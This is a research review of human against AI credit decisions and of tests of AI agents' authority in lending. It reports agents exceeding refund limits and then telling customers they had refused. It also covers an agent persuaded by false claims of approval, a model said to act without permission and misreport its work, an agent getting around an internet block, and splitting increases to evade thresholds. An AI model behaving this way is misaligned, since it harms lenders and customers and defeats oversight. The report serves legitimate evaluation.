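Sutherland (2020), in *Technology is changing lending*, questions whether the slider gave anyone new discretion. Credit officers were already departing from the model by more than 50 per cent on average, so the slider and the emails about it may only have reminded them that they could. Sutherland also points out that the departures were almost three times as large for newer customers as for long-standing ones. If officers were using knowledge built up over years of dealing with a customer, the departures should be larger for long-standing customers.

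Costello and colleagues reply to the second point that suppliers reported investigating new customers closely, at a time when the model has little payment history to learn from. The data cannot show who is right. If Sutherland is, though, a lender could get some of the same benefit by prompting staff to reconsider particular accounts, without changing who has authority over them.

The experiment also tracked payments for only two months, which is too short to measure losses. An invoice a few days late is a weak sign of an eventual loss, particularly in trade credit, where many sound businesses pay late.

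Costello sits on the platform's advisory board and has seen the model's inputs under a non-disclosure agreement, so outsiders cannot check how the model works. The researchers also did not register in advance which groups of customers they would compare. They later ran an algorithm that searches for such groups, and it picked out private companies with little social media presence and at least four suppliers. This finding supports their account of where suppliers departed from the model, but it does not test where those departures improved results.

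### A lender that brought its loan officers back

Loan officers made the lending decisions at a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, from 2016 to 2020, and a model made them without human involvement from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then hired new loan officers and gave them the final say. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* that the company wanted to grow, but the model rejected so many applicants that it held back the business. Chinese regulators had capped interest rates, so the model could no longer offset high risk with a high rate.

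Under the new arrangement, the model analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to approve the application, how much to lend, at what rate and for how long. An officer then meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who handled the application before making the decision. The officer approves a credit line, which the company calls a loan, and the customer draws on it four times on average. The results should therefore apply to credit limits better than results for ordinary loans would, although they concern approvals of applications rather than increases for existing accounts.

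Chen and colleagues examined 18,490 credit lines that officers approved in 2024. The model had recommended refusing 61 per cent of them. Officers also offered larger lines, lower rates and longer terms than the model had suggested:

| Average per credit line | Model's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | CNY 126,947 | CNY 161,846 |
| Annual interest rate | 18.2% | 14.5% |
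| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit | CNY 13,377 (estimated) | CNY 13,153 |

#### How the study estimates the model's profit

Nobody can observe what would have happened on the model's terms, so Chen and colleagues estimate it. Their measure of an officer's contribution is:

deviation in profit = 100 × (actual profit − estimated profit on the model's terms) ÷ amount the customer drew

Profit is the present value of the customer's payments minus the amount lent. The estimate assumes that the customer would have borrowed and repaid in proportion to the model's limit, at the model's interest rate.

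In the paper's example, the model recommends a limit of CNY 100,000 at 15.8 per cent, and the officer approves CNY 200,000 at 13.8 per cent. The customer draws CNY 100,000 and repays it, and the company makes a profit of CNY 5,933. Because the model's limit was half the officer's, the method assumes that the customer would have drawn half as much under the model's terms, CNY 50,000, for a profit of CNY 3,491. It attributes the difference of CNY 2,442 to the officer, which is 2.44 per cent of the CNY 100,000 drawn.

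But the customer could have drawn the full CNY 100,000 under the model's limit. On the same repayment schedule, the estimated profit would then have been CNY 6,982, and the officer's lower rate would have cost the company CNY 1,049. The deviation would have changed from plus 2.44 per cent to minus 1.05 per cent. The sign of the result can therefore depend on a guess about how much of a smaller limit the customer would have used.

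On the paper's assumptions, the average deviation was about −0.5 per cent and the median was close to zero. Officers did better than the model in 52 per cent of cases. The average is lower than the median because some decisions turned out very badly. Even with the most extreme 1 per cent of values capped at each end, the worst deviation was −27 per cent and the best was 11 per cent.

Officers approved lines that were 27 per cent larger on average and earned slightly less profit per line. That may still suit a company that wants to grow, since most of these customers would have received no credit if it had followed the model. For a lender with limited funds, the lower profit is a poor return on the extra credit.

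#### Defaults and refusals that the estimate misses

In a conference discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Miao Liu of Boston College objects most strongly to the assumption that a customer's chance of default is the same whatever the size, rate or length of the loan. Because of this assumption, the method misses the most damaging mistake an officer can make, which is lending so much that the loan itself causes the customer to default.

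If an officer doubles the model's CNY 100,000 limit and the customer draws it all and defaults, the company loses CNY 120,000 after recovering 40 per cent. The method assumes that the customer would also have defaulted on the original limit, at a cost of CNY 60,000, and so attributes the other CNY 60,000 to the officer's decision. If the customer would have repaid the smaller debt and earned the company CNY 10,000, the decision actually cost CNY 130,000.

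The sample also includes only credit lines that officers approved, so it leaves out cases where the model recommended approval and the officer refused. Some of these refusals may have saved the company money, and others may have turned away good customers. Liu suggests that the omission would matter little if such refusals made up less than 5 per cent of the total, but would call for stronger warnings at 20 or 30 per cent.

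Ignoring the effect of debt on default makes generous officers look better than they were, and leaving out refusals could hide some of their most useful work. The finding that officers roughly matched the model could therefore overstate or understate their performance.

### Underwriters against machines

Liu's earlier study, *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (2020), used more than 30,000 loans from 2011 to 2015 at another Chinese small-business lender, which used no model to rate borrowers at the time. The lender assigned applicants to officers at random and charged nearly everyone the same interest rate, so the officers' main choice was how much to lend.

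Liu trained a model on part of the data to predict repayment and used it to redistribute the loans in the rest. Within each month, the largest loans went to the applicants with the lowest predicted risk and the smallest to those with the highest. Total lending could not exceed what the officers had lent, and no applicant could receive more than they had requested. Liu estimates that this would have raised profit by at least 38 per cent. Unlike the study of the Zhejiang lender, the calculation allows the size of a loan to affect its outcome. The estimate is still retrospective, because nobody received a loan on the model's terms.

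The officers struggled to combine large amounts of data. Liu found 147 variables that helped to predict repayment, but individual officers used only 25 to 56 of them, mostly by simply adding up their effects. Officers also cut loans by more than the risk justified when they saw strikingly bad figures, such as a sharp fall in cash flow. Such figures did indicate higher risk, since 28 per cent of borrowers who defaulted had at least one, compared with 16 per cent of those who repaid.

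A large US car lender randomly assigned each of about 2 million applications to an automated system or a human underwriter, and about 140,000 became loans. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) reports that the profit rate on the machine's loans was 2.7 percentage points, or 10 per cent, above the human underwriters' 26.4 per cent. The machine's loans carried interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher and were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default. Its advantage was greatest on complex applications, where one might expect human judgement to help most.

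Of the four studies, this study gives the strongest evidence that a machine can do better than people, because the lender made some real loans on the machine's decisions and others on people's. Its loans were also the least like business credit limits, because the borrowers were consumers, each loan was secured by a car, and the amount was fixed at the start.

| Study | Arrangement | Result | Main weakness |
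|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | Suppliers see the model's line, and half get a slider to change it | Fewer late payments, mainly among private companies without social media | Only two months of results |
| Chen and colleagues | Officers see the model's recommendation and decide | Officers' profit is close to the model's estimated profit | The model's profit is hypothetical |
| Liu | A model redistributes loans that officers made without one | Estimated profit rises by at least 38% | No borrower received a loan on the model's terms |
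| Jansen and colleagues | Each application goes at random to a machine or a person | The machine's loans are 10% more profitable | Consumer car loans |

The results conflict less than they seem to because the studies tested different tasks. Liu and Jansen and colleagues measured how well people assess a borrower without a model, and a machine is better at weighing dozens of numbers. Suppliers on Credit2B start with the model's answer and only have to decide whether they know something that would change it. The Credit2B experiment did not compare these suppliers with a fully automated lender, so its finding in favor of human discretion is compatible with poor results for people who work alone.

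The Zhejiang officers also started with a model's answer and, on average, did no better than the model. One possible reason is that a 30-minute meeting reveals less than regular trade with a customer. Another is that the company brought its officers back to approve more loans and initially had no formal policy for judging the quality of the loans they approved.

### What makes a review better or worse

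The Zhejiang study is most useful for comparing human decisions with one another. The researchers read the officers' written comments and looked at when and under what conditions the officers made each decision. The table shows how the deviation in profit, as a percentage of the amount drawn, differed when each condition was present.

| Condition | Difference in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|
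| Comments mention support from the customer's family | +0.86 |
| Comments explain a lawsuit | +0.60 |
| Comments are unusually long | +0.52 |
| Comments discuss the customer's supply chain | +0.51 |
| An existing client or acquaintance referred the customer | +0.22 |
| Customer also has loans from other lenders | −1.39 |
| Officer and customer come from the same province | −1.05 |
| Officer sets a rate no higher than the sales employee suggested | −0.93 |
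| Officer is behind colleagues in the number of approvals | −0.70 |
| Officer has little recent experience of the customer's industry | −0.68 |
| Decision comes between 4 and 5 pm on a Friday | −0.63 |
| Decision comes in the half hour before dinner | −0.37 |
| Decision comes during the busiest hours | −0.24 |

#### Knowledge that the model lacks

The positive figures mostly concern *soft information*, facts and impressions that are hard to reduce to a number. One officer noted that a customer was the plaintiff in a pending legal case. A model that counts lawsuits might treat that customer like one whose creditors were suing it. Another officer recorded that a customer's son was willing to help pay the interest.

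Liu's earlier study offers some support. The part of an officer's decision that the recorded data could not explain still helped to predict how the loan turned out, which suggests that officers learned something useful from phone calls and photographs. An alarming figure in the accounts led officers to cut loans too far, but it also led them to gather more of this information and to ask the right customers for an explanation.

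However, as Liu argues, the Zhejiang figures probably overstate the value of soft information. The sample contains only approved customers, so the comments lean towards good news. An officer who learned that a family had refused to help might have rejected the application, and the case would not appear in the sample.

A reviewer is most likely to improve a decision about a limit increase if they have spoken to the customer or to someone who deals with the customer. A credit manager who sees only the ledger data the agent has already read is more like Liu's officers, who did worse than a model with the same data.

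#### Personal ties and targets

Officers did worse with customers from their own province, perhaps because they were more lenient with those customers. They also did worse when they agreed to a rate as low as the sales employee wanted. The researchers treat this agreement as a sign of a personal connection between the officer and the sales employee, though the officer may just have given in to a persuasive colleague.

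The company encouraged officers to compete on volume. It displayed their progress on a large screen in their meeting room, and those who fell behind made worse decisions. On 1 July 2024, the company began giving equal weight to the number of approvals and the default rate on loans from the previous 12 months. After that, the effects of shared origins and Friday afternoons were no longer statistically significant, but falling behind colleagues was still associated with worse decisions. The change applied to everyone at once, so other events in those months could explain part of the difference.

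Competition had a similarly harmful effect in the car-loan study. The lender bids against rivals for loans from dealers, and it placed restrictions on high-risk borrowers who wanted to borrow more than 125 per cent of the car's value. Human underwriters favoured risky borrowers whose loans were just below that threshold and gave them lower rates. In this group, loans underwritten by the machine were 8 percentage points less likely to default within three years than those underwritten by humans. The poorer results for contested customers on Credit2B are consistent with this.

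A sales team that asks for a higher limit puts the same kind of pressure on a credit manager. Requiring a signature does little to protect the lender if the person who signs gains from the sale. An agent can be similarly biased toward approval, even without a bonus, if its instructions reward it for releasing blocked orders.

#### Complexity and fatigue

The largest negative figure in the table is for customers with loans from other lenders. Chen and colleagues attribute it to complexity, since the officer has to work out how several debts affect each other. But the reason may instead be that these customers are riskier. Officers usually lent more than the model recommended, so the method would attribute larger losses to them for any group that defaults often, however careful their reviews were.

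The evidence on fatigue is weaker. Decisions were slightly worse in the busiest hours and before dinner, but neither these effects nor the Friday effect were statistically significant when the researchers included all the conditions together. Each condition in the table explains only a small part of why some decisions did better than others. When the researchers split the year in two, fatigue mattered only after the company began to judge officers on defaults. The researchers suggest that the new policy made each decision more demanding.

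Workload still matters for sign-off, because software can produce proposals faster than people can read them. If a person spends 30 minutes on each proposal, as in Zhejiang, reviewing 500 proposed increases a month takes 250 hours, or about one and a half full-time jobs. At one minute each, the reviews take just over eight hours, but the reviewer has no time to phone anyone.

### Accepting the machine's figure unread

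*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, which leaves the lender paying for a safeguard it does not have. The opposite, *algorithm aversion*, is the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which leads reviewers to replace good decisions with worse ones.

None of the four studies measures automation bias directly. The Zhejiang officers clearly did not simply follow the model's recommendations, but the company had hired them to depart from it. On Credit2B, about a quarter of balances matched the recommended line almost exactly, but the suppliers may have checked the figure and agreed with it, or never thought about it. A lender whose credit manager approves 98 per cent of an agent's proposals has the same difficulty telling whether the manager is checking them, because a careful reviewer with a good agent can produce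 the same record as a careless reviewer with a bad one.

Varying the machine's score at random is one way to tell whether it influences reviewers or they would have made the same decision anyway. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a field experiment of this kind in admissions at a selective US college. Two equally reasonable models can give the same applicant different scores, and the experiment tests whether that arbitrary difference changes the human decision. According to the paper, earlier evidence is mixed and comes largely from laboratories, or from workplaces where nobody had randomised which score a person saw.

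A lender could test its own staff by giving two credit managers the same customer file, showing one a proposed limit of $60,000 and the other $80,000, and repeating this with other files. If the managers usually approve whatever figure they see, their approval adds little. If they settle on similar limits regardless of the proposal, they are using their own judgement, although that judgement could still be wrong.

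A newer lending experiment suggests that showing reviewers the machine's reasons helps. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Tian Lu of Arizona State University describes a study that varied whether loan evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. Seeing the reasons made evaluators' disagreements with the algorithm more accurate, but not much more frequent. Evaluators who saw them were better at spotting reasons that contradicted each other or did not fit the borrower. Too much disagreement made decisions worse.

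Lu gives no figures in the interview, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge, but the mechanism makes sense for limit increases. If an agent cites prompt payment as its reason for raising a limit, a credit manager who knows the customer has three overdue invoices can see at once that something is wrong. The manager would have no reasoning to check if the agent gave only a figure of $80,000.

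### Testing sign-off on limit increases

None of these studies randomly assigned some limit increases to take effect immediately and others to wait for a person's approval. *Machine + Man* randomised a tool for changing the model's figure, *Rise of the Machines* randomised who made the whole decision, and Lu's study randomised access to the algorithm's reasons. Good field experiments on automated decisions are rare, and *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) calls them "still a nascent effort".

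In these studies, much of the apparent benefit of human judgement came from lending more than the machine advised. Suppliers with the slider made their largest changes upwards. The Zhejiang officers approved thousands of customers whom the model would have refused, and Lu's evaluators improved decisions mainly by approving sound applicants who would otherwise have been refused. However, a credit manager who signs off an agent's proposals can usually only reduce or block them, and never sees the good customers whose limits the agent left alone.

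The lender in Liu's earlier study had a control closer to this kind of veto. After an officer approved a loan, the system sent it at random to one of 12 credit managers, who rejected 20 per cent of the loans. But Liu says they generally rejected loans because the lender was short of funds, so the rejections are weak evidence of how well the managers could spot a bad loan.

A veto can be worthwhile even if the reviewer catches only a few bad increases. At a 3 per cent default rate, about 15 of the hypothetical lender's 500 increases end in default. The lender loses $5,600 on each default and earns $400 from each sound customer. Reviewing every increase at $30 each costs $15,000. The reviewer covers that cost by blocking three of the 15 bad increases, if they wrongly block no more than four of the other 485. If they block the same three but wrongly block 20 others, the lender loses $6,200 on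 the review.

Comparing default rates with and without sign-off would take thousands of customers, but a lender can learn a lot from a smaller test. It could have a credit manager decide on every proposed increase, then grant a random sample of those the manager refuses. If the customers in that sample default more often than the break-even rate of 6.7 per cent, the manager is right to refuse such increases.

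If the true default rate among refused customers is 15 per cent, the lender would need to grant about 90 of these refused increases to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the rate is above break-even. It should expect to lose about $45,000 on them, or $500 each, and would have to wait a year for the results. Smaller increases would make the test cheaper, but they might not cause the defaults that the manager feared. The manager should also not know which refusals will be overruled, because a manager who expects to be overruled may stop reading the files.

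## Tests of whether AI agents keep to their authority

A lender that stops requiring human approval relies on the agent to stay within the authority it was given. Researchers can test this by giving an agent written business rules, letting it change records or spend money, and checking whether it followed the rules. The agents in these tests run on large language models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT.

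No published test seems to measure how often AI agents exceed their authority when raising business customers' credit limits. The closest tests involve refunds, account changes and a small shop. They show how agents break rules, but their error rates do not apply directly to credit limits.

### Refund limits at a simulated bank

Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, built a simulated retail bank with a forty-section manual. Under one rule, the agent could refund up to €50 in fees to a consumer or €200 to a business per conversation, and had to escalate anything larger to a supervisor. The limit works like an approval threshold with a small cumulative cap, because refunds in the same conversation are added together. Other rules set a 14-day window for withdrawing from a consumer loan and a 13-month limit on refund claims for unauthorised payments.

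Four language models each handled 156 cases under five software set-ups, for a total of 3,120 conversations. The simulated bank carried out whatever the agent tried to do, including forbidden actions. A program scored each conversation from the agent's actions and messages. It counted a breach if the agent did or disclosed something the manual forbade, and separately counted failures to do something the manual required.

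The agents broke a rule in 287 conversations, or about 9 per cent. In one set-up, a second copy of the same model reviewed every action and message, and could block any of them. The table compares the share of cases handled correctly with and without this reviewer.

| | Agent alone | Agent with reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Fee refunds | 88% | 96% |
| Unauthorised payments | 69% | 88% |
| Withdrawal from a consumer loan | 67% | 67% |
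| All cases | 89% | 92% |

The reviewer cut breaches from 9.6 to 6.4 per cent of conversations without making the agent turn down more permitted requests. But it made no difference to loan withdrawals, probably because it miscounted the days in the same way as the agent. Credit rules often depend on dates too, such as a minimum wait between increases. Ordinary code can do that arithmetic more reliably than a second language model.

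The agents had done much better in a pilot, getting at least 97 per cent of cases correct in every set-up. The pilot used a shorter manual, a single message from each customer and elapsed time already counted in days. A lender that tests an agent on similarly simple examples could also overestimate its accuracy.

The software around the model also affected accuracy. One model handled 94 per cent of cases correctly with the reviewer, but only 82 per cent when it had to search for the relevant parts of the manual. The differences between models could partly be chance, but a lender should still test the whole system it plans to use and retest it after changing any part.

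In about a quarter of the breaches, the agent took an action and then told the customer that it had not. Typically, it processed a late loan withdrawal, then said that the deadline had passed. In some cases it had listed its actions first and corrected the date only while writing the message. Huyut used two language models to identify these denials, and the customer's scripted reply may have prompted some of them, so the figure is approximate. An agent could similarly raise a credit limit and tell the customer that it had refused, and a manager who read only the conversation would think that it had correctly refused.

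Huyut tested models of moderate size with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. Stronger models might do better. Many of the cases also fell close to a limit or deadline, where mistakes are more likely than in routine work.

### A shop with an AI manager

Huyut's reviewer could compare each action with a written rule, but an AI approver in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) had to judge how generous to be. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, worked with Andon Labs to let an agent named Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, staff talked the agent into selling goods at a loss, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run such a business.

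For the second phase, Anthropic upgraded the model, expanded to other offices and added another agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Seymour Cash set sales targets and told Claudius that all financial decisions needed its approval. Seymour Cash refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers, but approved about eight times as many.

Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved. However, Seymour Cash, the approver, tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up the revenue entirely. Anthropic suggests that Seymour Cash shared many of Claudius's weaknesses because both agents ran on the same model.

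The experiment had no fixed number of trials or consistent way to score a breach, and many of the customers were staff members trying to trick the agents. It therefore gives no useful error rate, but it suggests that a lender should not treat a second AI agent as an independent credit manager. A second agent is probably more useful for checking whether an increase exceeds a stated amount than for deciding whether a customer deserves an exception.

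Written procedures helped more than the chief executive did. When Anthropic told Claudius to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, its quotes became more realistic. Claudius also had no direct access to a payment system, so it had to go through a person before buying anything.

### A credit-limit request, and steps that agents skip

One published test, τ-Banking, includes a request for a higher credit limit. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduced it as a set of 97 customer-service tasks at an invented financial company. Like other tests in the τ-bench family, it has agents talk to simulated customers and change records. The agent must search about 700 documents to find the company's policies and some of the tools it needs.

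The credit-limit task tests whether an agent can plan, not whether it exceeds its authority. A customer wants to dispute a transaction and get a higher limit. The bank automatically rejects limit increases while a dispute is pending, so the agent must resolve the dispute before it requests the increase. Many agents instead followed the order in which the customer made the requests. This mistake prevents the customer from getting the increase but does not expose the bank to a larger loss.

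Shi and colleagues score each task by comparing the final database with the correct one. The best combination of model and search method completed 25.5 per cent of tasks on average. Even when the researchers supplied all the necessary documents, the best result was 39.7 per cent. An agent can fail by doing too little as well as too much, so these figures do not measure how often agents exceed their authority.

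Checking only the final database can also make an agent look better than it is. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 tasks in banking and five other regulated fields. The agents reached the right result in 69 per cent of 840 runs, but they both reached it and followed the required procedure in only 14 per cent. For example, an agent might file a payment dispute correctly but leave out a notice that US rules require.

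A program checked the order of the agent's steps and its permissions, and a language model checked its wording. A run failed if any single item failed, so a missing notice counted as much as an unauthorised action. The 14 per cent figure partly reflects this strict standard. Still, an agent could choose the same credit limit as a careful analyst but skip a required approval, and a lender that checked only the new limit would not notice.

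### A small error rate over many decisions

Average accuracy can also hide the risk of using an agent thousands of times. Suppose an agent obeys its credit limit rules in 99.9 per cent of decisions, and each error is independent of the others. Its chance of making 1,000 decisions without a breach is:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37 per cent

The table shows the chance of getting through different numbers of decisions without a breach. If the hypothetical lender with 2,000 customers has an agent review every account monthly, the agent makes 24,000 decisions a year, so the lender has a 63 per cent chance of at least one breach.

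| Chance of obeying the rules each time | 100 decisions | 1,000 decisions | 24,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | Almost zero |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | Almost zero |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 9% |

A lender can tolerate some breaches if each one is small, but an agent that adds an extra zero to a $10,000 increase raises the customer's limit by $100,000. A ceiling enforced in code limits the damage from such a mistake, while higher average accuracy only makes it less frequent.

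Test cases are often deliberately difficult, so a lender needs to adjust error rates from tests before using them in this calculation. If an agent breaks the rules in 4 per cent of cases near its threshold, and 5 per cent of all decisions are that close, it breaks them in 0.2 per cent of decisions overall. The chance of 1,000 decisions without a breach is then about 13 per cent.

#### When errors come together

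The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but an agent that misreads a rule may make the same mistake with every customer the rule applies to. Suppose the 1,000 decisions fall into 20 groups of 50, and the agent gets each group either entirely right or entirely wrong. If each group has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of no breach rises to 98 per cent. The average number of breaches is still one, but the lender has about a 2 per cent chance of 50 or more.

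A trial without breaches is weaker evidence that an agent keeps to its authority if its errors come in groups. If errors are independent, about 3,000 decisions without a breach would show with 95 per cent confidence that the breach rate is below 0.1 per cent. If decisions go wrong together in groups of 50, the lender would need about 3,000 groups without a breach, or 150,000 decisions, to show the same.

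In the τ-Banking results, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reliably completed some tasks and repeatedly failed others. With one search method, it completed 24.7 per cent of tasks on average and succeeded in all four attempts at 13.4 per cent of them. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, it would have succeeded in all four attempts at only 0.4 per cent of tasks.

A lender therefore learns more from testing an agent on many different customers than from running the same few files repeatedly. Some repetition is still useful, because the gap between 24.7 and 13.4 per cent shows that the model completed some tasks only part of the time, so an agent that handles a difficult file correctly once may get it wrong later.

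### How an agent might wrongly raise a limit

#### Misreading a rule

Suppose a lender tells its agent that it "may approve limits up to $10,000 without sign-off". If a customer asks to raise a limit from $40,000 to $50,000, the agent should refer the request to a person. But it might read the rule as permission to add up to $10,000 to any customer's limit. A credit analyst would probably know from previous cases what the lender meant.

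Unclear rules also make tests harder to score. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) cites audits of τ-bench tests in which small ambiguities in the rules could change whether a run counted as a success. Some instructions set no measurable limit. In *Project Vend*, a blog post about the shop's first phase, Willison quotes one against placing orders "excessively larger" than the machine could hold.

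An agent may also miss a rule it has to look up. In Huyut's set-up with a searchable manual, agents broke the rules in 17 per cent of conversations where they had not retrieved a relevant section, compared with 10 per cent where they had.

#### Yielding to persuasion

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) counts it as a breach when an agent makes an unauthorised exception after an emotional appeal, believes a false claim of authority, or bends a rule because a customer threatens to complain. A customer or salesperson could make such an appeal, claim or threat to get a higher credit limit.

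During a vote in Project Vend on what to name the AI chief executive, a staff member convinced the AI agent Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted the same way. Claudius ended up announcing that an employee named Mihir had been elected chief executive, and Anthropic's team had to step in. A lender's agent could make a similar mistake if a salesperson falsely told it that the finance director had approved a higher credit limit.

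Agents can also believe customers over the bank's records. In one τ-Banking task, the system shows a dispute is still under review, but the customer claims the bank has approved it and asks for the money. Many agents paid without checking. Shi and colleagues attribute about 4 per cent of failures to this misplaced trust. An agent that handles limit increases should check any claimed approval or payment against the lender's records.

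#### Pursuing a sales target

Huyut tested whether mild pressure leads agents to break rules by making the customer impatient and telling the agent that its evaluation depended on customer satisfaction and sales. The agent broke rules in 9.7 per cent of conversations with this pressure and 8.8 per cent without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

That result may understate the risk, because Huyut's rules remained clear and the agent gained little by breaking them. Huyut notes that Okamoto and colleagues (2026) found larger effects when purchasing agents faced financial incentives and pressure from managers. In Project Vend, Seymour Cash approved most requests for leniency while pursuing a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, but Anthropic did not test whether the target caused the approvals.

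#### Trusting false text

An agent may also raise a limit because it trusts false information or instructions in a document it has read.

### Newer models and GPT-6.1 Astra

Newer models complete more of these tasks. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives Qwen3.8 Max the highest τ-Banking score, 51.3 per cent, about twice the best result Shi and colleagues reported. The test set-ups could differ, which might explain some of the improvement.

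Scores are higher on simpler sets of rules. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.3 per cent on customer-service tasks at a simulated phone company, according to LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*. *PolicyGuide* (2026) says each task requires the agent either to make the correct change or to refuse a request that breaks the rules. If its errors were independent, an agent with this score would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of completing 1,000 such tasks without a failure.

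A more capable model may also be more likely to act without permission. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

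Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes tests in which GPT-6.1 Astra continued working without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. The article gives no failure rate, and the tests were not specifically about lending. In a separate incident on 20 September, an agent using a different OpenAI model got around a block on internet access during training.

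Jain also said that GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to give up on difficult work, but that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. The same conflict could arise when a lender asks an agent to clear a list of blocked orders. A persistent agent might split one large increase into several small ones to get around an approval threshold. The lender should test for this behaviour before moving to a newer model, even if that model scores better overall.

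### Testing an agent on limit increases

Two projects come closer to business credit, but neither tests whether an agent keeps to its authority when raising credit limits. *CRMArena-Pro* (2025) tests agents on sales between businesses, including finding invalid items in a price quote. According to PolicyGuide, the rule-following tests in *CRMArena-Pro* concern confidentiality. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) presents a prototype at Erste Bank that checks corporate loan applications against the bank's lending policy but does not change credit limits.

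A lender could adapt Huyut's method by giving its agent a copy of the ledger filled with invented customers. Some requests should fall just below the approval threshold and others just above it. The test should also include several small increases, requested on different days, that together exceed the cumulative cap. Huyut's test did not cover this case because its refund limit applied only within one conversation. Other cases could include a request for a limit above the insured amount, or a salesperson who falsely claims to have approval.

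The lender should score the agent by the changes it makes to the copied ledger. For the test, the lender should switch off the code that normally blocks oversized increases, so that it can see how often the agent tries to exceed its authority. It should also count the permitted increases that the agent refuses, because an agent that never raises a limit would otherwise get a perfect score.

This test is much faster than measuring defaults, because the lender can see a breach as soon as the agent changes the ledger. But it cannot show whether the permitted increases are sensible, because an agent could obey every rule and still give more credit to customers who will not repay.

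## Approval thresholds in working credit systems

An agent that follows every rule can still lend badly if the rules are loose, so a lender has to decide which increases need a person's approval. Most companies that use AI for business credit leave the final decision to people, but some let software approve small or low-risk requests.

### Where companies place sign-off

Billtrust sells software that suppliers use to bill customers and collect payment. In March 2026 it launched Agentic Credit Lines, which recommends higher or lower credit limits. In its launch announcement, Billtrust (2026) describes a risk score for every customer, based on outside ratings and 12 months of payments, overdue balances, disputes and credit use. According to Billtrust's *Agentic AI for Credit Management* (2026), human credit managers review, approve and make every change themselves.

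The product's thresholds determine which accounts the credit team reviews, not which changes need approval. If the software wrongly treats an account as unremarkable, the team might not review it, and its limit would then stay the same. This does little harm if the account was a candidate for an increase, but it matters more if the limit should come down.

HighRadius, which sells similar software, allows more automation. It says its agents can approve low-risk customers or small limit requests under preset rules and send riskier cases up a hierarchy of approvers. It advises new users to start with a narrow task, such as checking documents for credit lines below $10,000. It also recommends that people make the final decision in complex or high-risk cases.

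HighRadius's marketing is less clear about who controls the rules. The company describes agents that apply predefined policies, but also says that agentic AI "makes its own playbook as it goes". It says that in borderline cases the AI "adapts risk thresholds" or escalates the application according to predefined logic. A threshold that the software can relax is a weak control, so a supplier should find out exactly what the software can adapt before buying it. HighRadius also advertises that one customer automatically releases 75 per cent of its blocked orders, but this vendor's claim does not show how many of those orders went unpaid.

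Suppliers can also manage sign-off in their ledger systems. SAP and Microsoft Dynamics 365, for example, can hold a limit change in an approval workflow until an authorised person releases it.

DBS, a large Singaporean bank, uses AI agents to prepare credit memos for large corporate loans. The newsletter AI for FIs reports that roughly 70 to 80 agents gather records and assemble a draft. A relationship manager questions the draft and asks for its sources, and a credit manager decides on the loan. Each agent has a narrow job and limited permissions, and the bank checks the work between stages, so an early mistake is less likely to go unnoticed in the final memo.

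The same newsletter describes a consumer lender, Rockland Federal Credit Union in Massachusetts, that uses software to check car-loan files against 55 requirements. Lending staff handle the exceptions and make the loan decisions. Rockland says the software cut review time from about 20 minutes to two, which let it check all of its roughly 2,000 monthly files instead of 15 per cent of them.

Other lenders have removed the human approver or plan to do so. MYbank, a Chinese online bank affiliated with Ant Group, has long advertised small-business loans that take three minutes to apply for and one second to approve, with no human involvement. In Egypt, the fintech Klivvr expects to soon let AI agents make underwriting decisions without human approval, according to the business news outlet EnterpriseAM. Klivvr mainly serves consumers, and EnterpriseAM gives no loan sizes or ceilings.

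| Company | Type of credit | What the software does | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billtrust | Trade credit | Recommends a limit | A credit manager |
| HighRadius | Trade credit | Approves small or low-risk requests | People approve the rest |
| DBS | Large corporate loans | Drafts the credit memo | A credit manager |
| Rockland | Consumer car loans | Checks loan files | Lending staff |
| MYbank | Small-business loans | Approves applications | Nobody |
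| Klivvr (planned) | Mainly consumer credit | Makes underwriting decisions | Nobody |

HighRadius's product comes closest to an agent that raises business credit limits without human approval. The DBS and MYbank examples concern loan approvals, so they are less useful for deciding how far an agent should be able to raise an existing limit.

### What a threshold can measure

The simplest threshold is a dollar amount, but an extra $10,000 raises a $200,000 limit by 5 per cent and a $2,000 limit by 500 per cent. A percentage threshold can allow large dollar increases on high limits, since 25 per cent of a $400,000 limit is $100,000. A lender can set both and require human approval if an increase exceeds either.

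Thresholds can also apply to the customer's total exposure after the increase, which should include related companies and all undrawn credit. An insured supplier can require sign-off for any increase that would take the customer above its insured limit.

A threshold based on risk grade gives the agent more freedom with safer customers. The grade should come from a model that the agent cannot alter. The lender should also check whether an earlier increase improved the grade only by lowering the share of credit in use.

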